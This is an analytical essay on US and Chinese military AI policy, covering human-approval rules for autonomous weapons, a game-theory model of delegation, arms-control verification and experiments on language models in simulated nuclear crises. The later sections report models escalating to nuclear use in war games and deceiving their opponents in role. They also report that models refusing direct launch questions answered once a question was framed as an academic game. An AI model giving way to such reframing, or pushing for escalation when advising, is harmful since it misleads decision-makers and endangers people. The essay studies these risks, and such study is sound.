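The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 does not exist yet. An internal memo dated 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). U.S. Southern Command set up a separate body with the same name for its own region in April 2026 (U.S. Southern Command, 2026, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*).

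The plan has grown quickly. In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a sub-unified command, which would sit beneath an existing one, but by September he wanted a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and equipment that the Army or Navy has. The administration asked Congress for about $54 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys autonomous systems, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Requests for all drone and counter-drone programs totaled nearly $74 billion.

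Lawyers and reporters disagree on how much of this needs Congress. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) argues that the president can create the command under existing law but may need Congress for the budget and buying powers. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires legislation. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress, but they write in their memo that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if no law passes.

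The command would give up less under a conventional limit than its name suggests. Its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. Remotely piloted drones do that too, and a human-approval rule wouldn't restrict them. The budget request doesn't show how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets. But a headquarters whose purpose is autonomous warfare will have officers, suppliers and budgets that depend on fewer restrictions, so a limit would probably be harder to adopt in 2028 than in 2026.

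### Chinese swarms and command software

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for its own forces, only diplomatic papers on what states in general should do. Evidence about its weapons comes mostly from demonstrations and technical writing. In 2020, a research arm of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group released a video of a truck launching small attack drones from 48 tubes. Such a video can show that the launcher works, but not whether a person chose the targets or whether the drones could keep coordinating under jamming.

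The technical articles Bresnick studied are better evidence of intent, such as the wish for uncrewed vehicles that keep operating on their own after losing contact, but they describe goals rather than finished weapons.

CSIS writes that no military has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing and striking a target, and that Russia has come closest. That would include China, though the article's evidence comes from Ukraine. CSIS later weakens this claim by saying that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", though the two statements may use different standards of autonomy. That ambiguity is a reason for caution about claims regarding China, including the White House's.

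### What a human-approval rule would change

CSIS reports that in Ukraine, three to six people typically work on a strike by one small drone, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that ratio, flying a thousand drones at once would take several thousand people. Software that flies the drones and finds targets would remove most of that work, and a person could still approve each strike. If each approval took ten seconds, one officer could handle 360 an hour. The shortage of people is therefore a good argument for automating flight and navigation, but a weaker one for letting the machine decide whom to attack.

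The risk of losing the radio link is a much better argument against a human-approval rule. Under such a rule, a drone that lost contact would have to return, wait, or attack only targets a person had already selected. In a heavily jammed area, this could make much of a swarm useless. China would also lose the ability to let weapons choose targets when they are out of contact, which would affect its underwater vehicles most.

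The United States would probably give up more than China under a human-approval rule. In a war over Taiwan, its drones would operate thousands of kilometres from home and depend partly on satellite links that China would try to disrupt, whereas many Chinese drones would fly within a few hundred kilometres of their own coast. The PLA also tends to wait for orders from the top, so the rule might change its methods less. These inferences from geography and command habits have not been tested in war. If they are right, American reluctance in Geneva has a military basis apart from distrust of China, and Beijing could offer such a rule knowing that it would hurt the United States more.

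One reason to use uncrewed weapons is that they keep crews out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft. A human-approval rule would still keep crews out of danger, because a remote pilot is as safe from capture as an autonomous drone's commander.

### Systems that affect both kinds of war

Conventional weapons can put pressure on a nuclear decision because conventional and nuclear forces share missiles, sensors and communications, an overlap strategists call entanglement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that adding AI to the weapons and decisions of two nuclear powers creates new and potentially destabilizing risks. Neither the Lima statement nor Directive 3000.09 addresses most of these risks.

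China's DF-26 is the standard example of a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It moves by road and can reach Guam. A DF-26 launcher on a conventional mission looks much like one on a nuclear mission, so an American officer who wants to destroy a conventional launcher may destroy a nuclear one. A human-approval rule would probably change little about firing a DF-26, because both militaries presumably still have officers decide when to use such valuable missiles. The rule could matter a great deal for weapons that hunt the launchers.

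A rule on attacks would not cover software that combines early-warning data, because that software is not a weapon. A useful limit would govern what information officers see, for example by requiring that they see the satellite and radar reports separately before the software's combined assessment. This would take a little more time but would preserve the independent check that dual phenomenology provides. China might give up more, since its analysts hope AI will make up for the country's lesser experience with warning systems, but there is too little evidence of what either side has installed to be sure.

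Cyber operations are a harder case. The Rocket Force runs both nuclear and conventional missiles, and an American commander trying to delay a conventional attack would want to disrupt its command network. If some of the same equipment carries nuclear orders, Beijing could conclude that the United States was preparing to disarm it. An autonomous cyber tool that spreads between computers may not be able to tell which orders each one carries. The Department of Defense excludes such tools from Directive 3000.09, so the reviews required for an armed drone don't apply, although cyber operations have other rules. Sisson's proposal that only humans should start such attacks would solve part of the problem, but a person could authorise the first intrusion without knowing where the software would spread.

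A human-approval rule would barely affect anti-submarine tracking, because an unarmed drone can follow a Chinese missile submarine for weeks without making an attack that needs approval. The directive excludes such drones too. Yet if China believed that American drones were following all its missile submarines, it would doubt that the submarines could survive the start of a war, and its leaders would have more reason to launch early or to give crews advance authority to launch. The directive also excludes mines. During the Cold War, the US Navy deployed a mine called CAPTOR, which listened for a submarine and released a torpedo at it without human approval. A conventional limit that exempted mines would permit a modern version.

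### How a conventional strike could shorten a nuclear decision

Suppose that, in a war over Taiwan, an American commander activates software that is authorized for the next six hours to find mobile missile launchers in one Chinese province and strike them with conventional ballistic missiles. No publicly known American system has this authority, but the 2023 directive would allow such a system after senior review.

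1. The software identifies four DF-26 launchers leaving their garrison. It recognises the vehicles but can't see which warheads they carry.
2. It fires from about 3,000 kilometres away. A ballistic missile takes roughly 15 minutes to fly that far.
3. Chinese satellites detect the launches. If the Pentagon's estimate for larger missiles applies, the alert takes up to four minutes to reach a command centre, which leaves about 11.
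4. Officers must find the leaders and explain that missiles are heading for units with a nuclear role. Nobody in Beijing knows whether the incoming warheads are nuclear or whether more missiles will follow.

American nuclear policy would make the fourth step harder. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war for policy, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in conventional wars, as Perry World House notes. Chinese leaders who read that could not assume that a launch of only a few missiles was conventional.

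Both governments would still be honouring the Lima statement, since people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese leaders would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, and no American would have chosen to attack nuclear-capable units at that moment. If a person had to approve each target, an officer might ask what the brigade was for and refer the question to a superior. That delay would come before the launch, when nobody in Beijing was yet under pressure.

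An officer who took ten minutes to check a strike on a mobile launcher might lose the target, because launchers survive by moving, and they would be among the targets the United States most wanted to destroy. Approval would not guarantee restraint either. An officer under fire might approve everything the software offered, and a human commander could order the same strike without any AI. The argument for requiring approval is that it gives an officer a chance to notice the danger.

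The danger of the eleven minutes depends on whether China keeps its warheads in storage or on missiles. If most are still in storage, China's leaders could not fire most of their nuclear force in that time. They would be more likely to order the warheads out of the depot, which takes hours, and the United States might see the convoys by satellite and treat them as preparation for a launch. If China attaches more warheads to missiles in peacetime, its leaders could launch them within the eleven minutes, and an autonomous hunt for launchers would become more dangerous even if the American software stayed the same.

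## Why a nuclear limit was easier to agree: the theory of arms competition

The United States and China would gain little from a machine that can order a nuclear launch, and a single mistake by it could destroy both countries. They would gain much more from a drone that picks its own targets, and its mistakes would usually be smaller. This is probably the main reason Biden and Xi could agree about nuclear launches but not about drones. A simple game-theory model makes the reasoning precise and shows how little we can infer about conventional weapons from an agreement on nuclear ones.

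### The delegation game

In this game, two rival states each decide whether to keep a human involved in a military decision or delegate it to a machine. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The game is only an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary, and their order matters more than their exact values.

- b is what a state gains by delegating while its rival keeps a human, for example because it shoots first.
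- d is what a state loses by keeping a human while its rival delegates.
- c is the expected cost of accidents when one state delegates, meaning the harm an accident would do multiplied by its probability. Both states pay it, because a machine that starts a war by mistake starts it for both.

If both states keep humans in control, each gets 0. If both delegate, their advantages cancel and each bears the harm from both states' accidents, for a payoff of −2c. Each cell below gives state A's payoff and then state B's.

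| | B keeps a human | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a human | 0, 0 | −d − c, b − c |
| A delegates | b − c, −d − c | −2c, −2c |

Suppose A expects B to keep a human. A gets 0 by doing the same and b − c by delegating, so it delegates if b > c. Suppose instead that A expects B to delegate. A gets −d − c by keeping a human and −2c by delegating, so it delegates if −2c > −d − c, or d > c. B's accidents harm A equally whether or not A delegates, so they don't affect A's decision.

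### Three cases

For a nuclear launch, let b = d = 1 and c = 10. The military stakes are low because a faster launch order adds little for a state whose submarines or hidden missiles would survive an attack. The expected loss from accidents is high even if accidents are rare, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 makes c equal 10.

| Nuclear launch | B keeps a human | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
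| A keeps a human | 0, 0 | −11, −9 |
| A delegates | −9, −11 | −20, −20 |

A does better keeping a human in control of launches whatever B does, since 0 beats −9 and −11 beats −20. A therefore does not have to trust B or know what B is doing. Even if B automated its launches, A would do worse by copying it.

Other nuclear powers may have more to gain from automation. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, the former National Security Council officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. A state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might gain from automation even if its rival kept humans in charge and didn't use machines to strike faster, a motive the game leaves out.

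For conventional combat, let b = d = 10 and c = 2.5. Speed and the ability to fight through jamming now matter a great deal, and a typical accident kills some people but does not destroy a country.

| Conventional combat | B keeps a human | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a human | 0, 0 | −12.5, 7.5 |
| A delegates | 7.5, −12.5 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and get −5. People who make the race argument are describing this case, and they are right that a state restraining itself alone would do worst of all. But if both states kept to a limit and left humans in control, each would get 0 instead of −5.

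The intermediate case has b = 4, d = 8 and c = 5. A state gains little if it alone delegates but loses a lot if it alone does not.

| Intermediate case | B keeps a human | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a human | 0, 0 | −13, −1 |
| A delegates | −1, −13 | −10, −10 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. A should keep a human if it thinks the probability p that B will do so is greater than (d − c)/(d − b), which is 3/4. A state that is 70 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would still delegate. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She was writing about AI safety in general, but a state in this case is in the same position. She thinks that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. In the game, too, it makes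 no difference whether A's confidence comes from trusting B or from watching it.

Some real weapons may belong in the intermediate case, such as software that hunts missile launchers that might carry nuclear warheads. A mistake by this software could start a nuclear crisis, so c is much higher than for a drone that attacks trucks.

The nuclear result holds even with large errors in the numbers, because the accident cost would have to fall by more than nine-tenths before either state wanted to delegate. The intermediate result is sensitive to such errors, since raising b from 4 to 6 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

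The game also simplifies by treating delegation as all or nothing, giving both states the same stakes and assuming that they know them. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would depend more than Chinese forces on long radio links, so American stakes might resemble the conventional case and Chinese stakes the intermediate one. The United States would then delegate regardless of what China did. China would delegate too, although it would have kept humans in control if the United States had.

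### What the Lima statement tells us about the stakes

If both governments meant what they affirmed in Lima, they judged that c exceeds both b and d for a nuclear launch. We can infer that order from the statement, but not the size of the gap. The lack of any procedure for checking compliance is weak evidence for the same order. In an intermediate case, each side would have wanted some assurance about the other, and neither is known to have asked for it. But each government might not have asked because it expected a refusal or feared a request to inspect its own systems in return.

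Vaddi's recollections offer a little support from inside the American government. He told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear weapons generally wondered why they should discuss AI at all when they had practical problems, such as how many more weapons the country needed. Officials who wanted to automate launches would be unlikely to show so little interest.

In the nuclear case each state keeps a human in control of nuclear use whatever it believes about the other, so two governments that completely distrusted each other could have made the same statement. The Lima agreement is therefore poor evidence that they could reach the 75 per cent confidence needed in the intermediate case.

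The game also does not explain why the statement came in November 2024, after China had declined a broader text in Seoul. If a human-controlled launch was always the better choice, the two governments could have said so years earlier. Vaynman, a political scientist, argues in a recent book that uncertainty about domestic politics can lead adversaries to make agreements. States that relied on informal understandings write them down to hedge against a change of leaders, usually with little monitoring. The Lima statement, which came 11 days after an American election, fits that pattern well. But it is only one case, and the officials who negotiated it have not said that the election affected them.

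The statement contains no information about b, c or d for conventional weapons. The absence of a conventional agreement doesn't identify them either, because two governments would fail to agree in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in the intermediate case if they were only 60 per cent sure of each other. The difference matters because reassurance would solve the intermediate case but not the prisoner's dilemma.

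Other evidence suggests that Beijing thinks the conventional stakes are high. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to The Straits Times. He cited AI-directed strikes in the US–Israeli war with Iran as a sign that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one. This is an official's opinion about AI in general, not an estimate of how much a human-approval rule would weaken a military. A person could have approved each target in the strikes he cited.

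### The objection that the promise is cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. The Lima statement looks like a clear example. Both states would keep a human in control of nuclear use decisions with or without it, so it changes neither government's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a formal model of arms agreements and set this situation aside at the start. If a state would not arm anyway, they write, no deal is needed.

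The promise doesn't reveal intentions either, because honest and dishonest governments have the same reason to make it. A state that secretly planned to automate its launches would still want its rival to keep humans in control, since its payoff would then be −9 instead of −20. It would gladly affirm human control if that encouraged the rival to do the same. The incentive is similar in the intermediate case, where a delegating state gets −1 against a restrained rival and −10 against one that also delegates.

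The 2024 statement may help by setting a limit that both countries recognize. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and concluded that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. They have also kept informal promises, and occasionally restrained themselves with no agreement at all. A simple rule that each side knows the other understands, such as "no gas", seems to matter more than legal status.

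The Lima statement meets their standards fairly well. Only two states had to agree, the rule is short, and the practice it excludes has little military value. It also came before either government was known to depend on an automated launch system. Scharre and Lamberth note that an early ban is easier because no part of the armed forces has yet built its plans and budgets around the weapon.

A conventional limit does much worse. They found that rules allowing submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime, while complete bans on a weapon lasted better. A rule requiring human control would be the type that failed, because it would let armies keep their drones and restrict how they use them. The ban on blinding lasers suggests a way around this. It covers lasers intended to blind people permanently but allows dazzlers, which blind them briefly and serve much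 the same purpose. The equivalent for drones would be a ban on some narrow use that armies could replace with something nearly as good.

The shared limit would become more useful if the incentives to automate grew. Software may become more reliable, which would lower c, or warning times may shrink, which would raise the value of speed. A leader who then wanted to automate would have to abandon his country's public position, though nobody knows how much that would deter him. The limit's terms are also less settled than they look, as Jiang warned when he asked for a shared definition. The Straits Times reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called human control an important point of convergence, though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

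The other reply is that if one side violated the statement, the other could quote its commitment back to it. But somebody would have to discover the violation first, probably through a defector, a leak or an accident. A government that built a machine to guarantee retaliation would have a reason to reveal its own violation if its aim was deterrence, because the machine deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union, however, built a semi-automatic retaliation system known as Dead Hand and kept it secret.

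A side that caught the other breaking the promise could also do little in response. According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies show restraint in war more from fear that the enemy will respond in kind than because of law or public disapproval. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German ones. That threat isn't credible in the nuclear version of the game, because if A discovered that B had automated its launches and did the same, A's own payoff would fall from −11 to −20. The promise therefore depends on each side's own interest in keeping it. Critics are right that this makes it redundant today, but it also means that if one side broke the promise, the other would still have reason to keep it.

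### Why a conventional limit needs verification

In the prisoner's dilemma a promise alone would fail, but a promise backed by a credible punishment might hold. Suppose the conventional game repeats every year, each state values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, and a state that discovers cheating responds by delegating from then on. A cheater gets 7.5 a year until its rival finds out and −5 a year afterwards, while a state that complies gets 0 a year. Cheating then leaves a state worse off than complying if it stays hidden for four years or less, and better off if it stays hidden for five. The calculation makes the limit look more stable than it would be, because a war might start in the second year and end before the punishment had any effect.

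Coe and Vaynman work this out more generally. In their model one state can secretly invest in arms, and the other can offer it better terms for not doing so. A deal without inspections holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. S is the benefit the deal creates for the two states, compared with having no deal. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, compared with being punished, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the weight both sides put on the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If a state can arm faster or gain more from arming, its rival must watch it more closely.

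If intelligence agencies cannot see enough to detect cheating, the monitored state can let inspectors in. But inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states will not reach a deal.

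Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example. It had no prohibited weapons left by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspections never reassured anyone. The 1922 agreement on warships, by contrast, needed no inspectors because spies could watch shipyards. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied (around Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over two centuries.

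They also conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. So the large military advantage of autonomous weapons isn't enough by itself to rule out a limit. The obstacle is that neither side can prove its restraint without revealing too much.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this problem is worse for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely if the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals secrets about much else if the technology is widespread. Where both are true, they expect a "dead zone" for arms control.

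They tested this on 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons. Drones, cyber weapons and motor vehicles fell into the dead zone, as did biotechnology and space technology in their later stages. States reached almost no agreements there. The one exception, the treaty banning biological weapons, has no working verification system.

A technology can leave or enter the dead zone. Early satellites were easy to tell apart and had few uses, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. (Scharre and Lamberth cite the same weapons as a case of unspoken restraint between the superpowers. Both descriptions can be partly right, since states can hold back without being able to agree on a text.)

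Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable challenges. This conclusion extends their theory beyond the cases they tested, because they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI is mostly that kind of technology. But their findings on drones and cyber weapons apply directly to a conventional limit.

### What an inspector would have to see

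A rule requiring a person to approve each attack is harder to verify than a ban on drones, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one can have the same airframe, sensors and warhead and differ only in whether the software requires a person's approval before an attack.

An inspector would have to examine a drone's targeting code or test the drone under realistic conditions to confirm that it waits for human approval before attacking. He would learn which features it uses to recognise a tank, from how far away it can do so, and how it responds to jamming. His own army could use this information to build better decoys and jammers. If other weapons shared the software, he would learn about those as well. The inspected state could also install a different version the next day.

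Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone knows as soon as a state has successfully armed. The situation here is worse, because a state that removed the approval step might keep that hidden until it fought a war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives further reasons for pessimism, including short development cycles and complicated supply chains. It warns that agreements without credible verification may add little to anyone's security. Still, while verification is out of reach, it recommends that states develop military AI cautiously and hold talks about the risks, rather than race.

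Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour that others can observe instead of the technology itself. A drone that hit a moving truck after losing every radio link would be suspicious, since no operator could have approved the strike at that moment. But its owner could claim that a person had selected the truck earlier, or that the drone trailed a fibre-optic cable. Others would also discover violations only after an attack.

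Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulties. Many governments let inspectors check uranium plants, which reveals little about their other forces, but the software and procedures for a nuclear launch are far more sensitive. The Lima statement is at least as hard to verify as a limit on drones. Biden and Xi could agree on it anyway because, if the nuclear case describes their stakes correctly, neither side's restraint depended on the other's.

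### Confidence-building and arms control

If neither government will accept inspections, both can still take steps that don't require them. Lonergan argued in early November 2026 that the US–China AI dialogue and incident channel are steps of this kind. They would not restrain either country's development of AI or change the balance between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and would judge them by whether they make the two sides more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely.

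Under her distinction, the channel has not failed just because both countries keep building autonomous weapons. Agreeing to a hotline also does not mean that a government has accepted limits.

The Lima statement is harder to classify because it does rule something out. Scharre and Lamberth define arms control broadly enough to include non-binding agreements about how states use weapons, so the statement qualifies. But they count an agreement as a success only if it restrains behaviour, and neither government is known to have dropped a plan because of this one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the statement as evidence of a shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war, and suggests building on that interest with measures such as agreements on human involvement in early warning. In practice the statement works more like a confidence-building measure, which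 is how Sullivan described it when he called it risk reduction.

Confidence-building can help in the delegation game by lowering c. If a hotline stops some accidents from growing into wars, two states that have both delegated will suffer less. In the conventional case, cutting c from 2.5 to 1.5 improves each side's result from −5 to −3. In the nuclear case, restraint remains the best choice even if c is halved, so a hotline does not give either state a reason to delegate.

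A hotline could do harm in the intermediate case. If it cut c from 5 to 3, b would exceed c, and each state would gain by delegating against a restrained rival. Two states that had trusted each other enough to keep humans in control would both delegate and get −6 instead of 0. Two states that had already delegated would benefit, getting −6 instead of −10.

Chinese officials have long made a similar complaint about military hotlines, that they make it safer for American forces to take risks near China. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an article on why Beijing ignores Washington's crisis line, takes its title from this complaint. The game shows that the complaint isn't absurd, though it is also convenient for a government that doesn't want to answer these calls.

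Even modest measures can also reveal sensitive information. Paul Triolo, the consultant who described how an incident channel might work, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects such information. A government that reports an escaped AI agent tells its rival something about its security and what its agents can do.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, sees promise in basing verifiable measures for uncrewed weapons on existing safety rules at sea and in the air, although it found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. Such a rule might set how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship. The warship's crew could check the distance with radar, and nobody would have to hand over any code. The rule is easy to check because it applies whether a person or a program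 is steering, but for the same reason it would not require human control.

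## Experiments on machines and people deciding in crises

The delegation game depends on the expected harm from accidents, which nobody can measure for a nuclear launch, but experiments offer some indirect evidence. Researchers have let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run imaginary states in a nuclear crisis, and have measured how often people accept bad advice from a machine.

### The King's College London tournament

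*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had the better nuclear force and the other the larger army.

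1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. Each announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.
3. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap.
4. If an action was at a nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push it up by one to three steps. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.
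5. A side that got far enough ahead in territory won outright.

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whichever side was ahead would win.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Many readers know the study from the claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. In King's College London's press release on the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

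Two of Payne's counts are easily confused because both come to 95 per cent of games. The first covers games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The second covers games in which at least one side reached step 450 or higher on a scale that ends at 1,000. Step 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but the second count also includes steps 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities and involve no explosion. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat although the nuclear threshold had not been crossed, so a few of the games may have had no nuclear explosion.

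The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These are shares of games, so a game with one strike in 40 turns counts the same as a game with a strike every turn. Payne's figures on how opponents responded cover 28 choices at step 450 or above, excluding any made on a game's last turn. Even if every last-turn choice was also at that level, such choices would make up only about one in ten of the roughly 650 that the two sides made.

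All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. In one, Gemini chose it after a briefing that the enemy was about to launch. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels of escalation, but the accident rule raised them to all-out war.

The rules encouraged escalation. The player that took the more escalatory action gained territory, civilian deaths carried no penalty, and threats against cities earned full credit only after a player had crossed the nuclear threshold. The models read in one briefing that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but a concession would usually have lost it territory.

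The scoring does not explain why GPT-5.2 reached step 450 in only one of its six games without a deadline but in all eight with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the briefing, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. If the deadline did matter, that is worrying, because leaders have only minutes to decide after a warning of nuclear attack.

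The games are most informative about accidental escalation. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of them, and the opponent backed down in only four of the 28 cases in which a model chose step 450 or above. The games are much less informative about AI acting against its operators' intentions, because the models deceived their opponents while playing the roles Payne had given them.

### Earlier and later tests of language models

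Two studies from 2024 had already found that models tend to escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, in rare cases using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

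The models in Payne's tournament kept track of an opponent over many turns, judged whether its threats were credible and tried to exploit its reputation. But the tournament had no human players, so we cannot tell from his study whether officials under the same rules would have escalated less.

No independent team is known to have repeated the tournament. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a different test on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios, varied which nuclear-armed state was deciding, and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models faced no opponent and received no score. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent.

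These results differ from Payne's as one would expect if his scoring caused much of the nuclear use. But the difference could also arise because a single question leaves out the escalating moves and countermoves that his games were meant to produce.

Variation in the models' answers may matter more to a government than the averages. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently.

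The models' advice also varied with the country making the decision. They chose nuclear options in about 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. GLM and DeepSeek, the two models that chose nuclear options most often, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose them least often. The results therefore give Washington no reason to assume that Chinese models as a group are more aggressive.

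*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models chose the last move of an invented conflict where only their own side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching, but all nine took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore not predict its answer to a real request, and a planner could get past a refusal by calling the request an exercise.

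### People advised by machines

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation. The harm from bad advice then depends on the people who receive it.

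Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, while algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves to be trusted. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples were urban. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

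People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to ignore it. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background. A senior official who has just had a short briefing on AI may therefore be in the group most inclined to rely on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report on the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias they used only the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer by looking. They estimate that wrong advice from the AI changed a cadet's answer 8.3 per cent of the time and a civilian's 18.2 per cent. The margins of error are wide, about 4 to 12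 per cent for cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for civilians, but they do not overlap. (The same article also gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. Those appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.)

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who already had the right answer. It counts people as rejecting advice if they did not change their answer, and its total of 1,592 civilian rounds is about the number in which the AI gave any advice on an easier aircraft.

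The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong whether or not the adviser was described as tested, so the description did not help the cadets judge the advice. Officers who trust a system because someone tells them it is well tested depend on that person being right.

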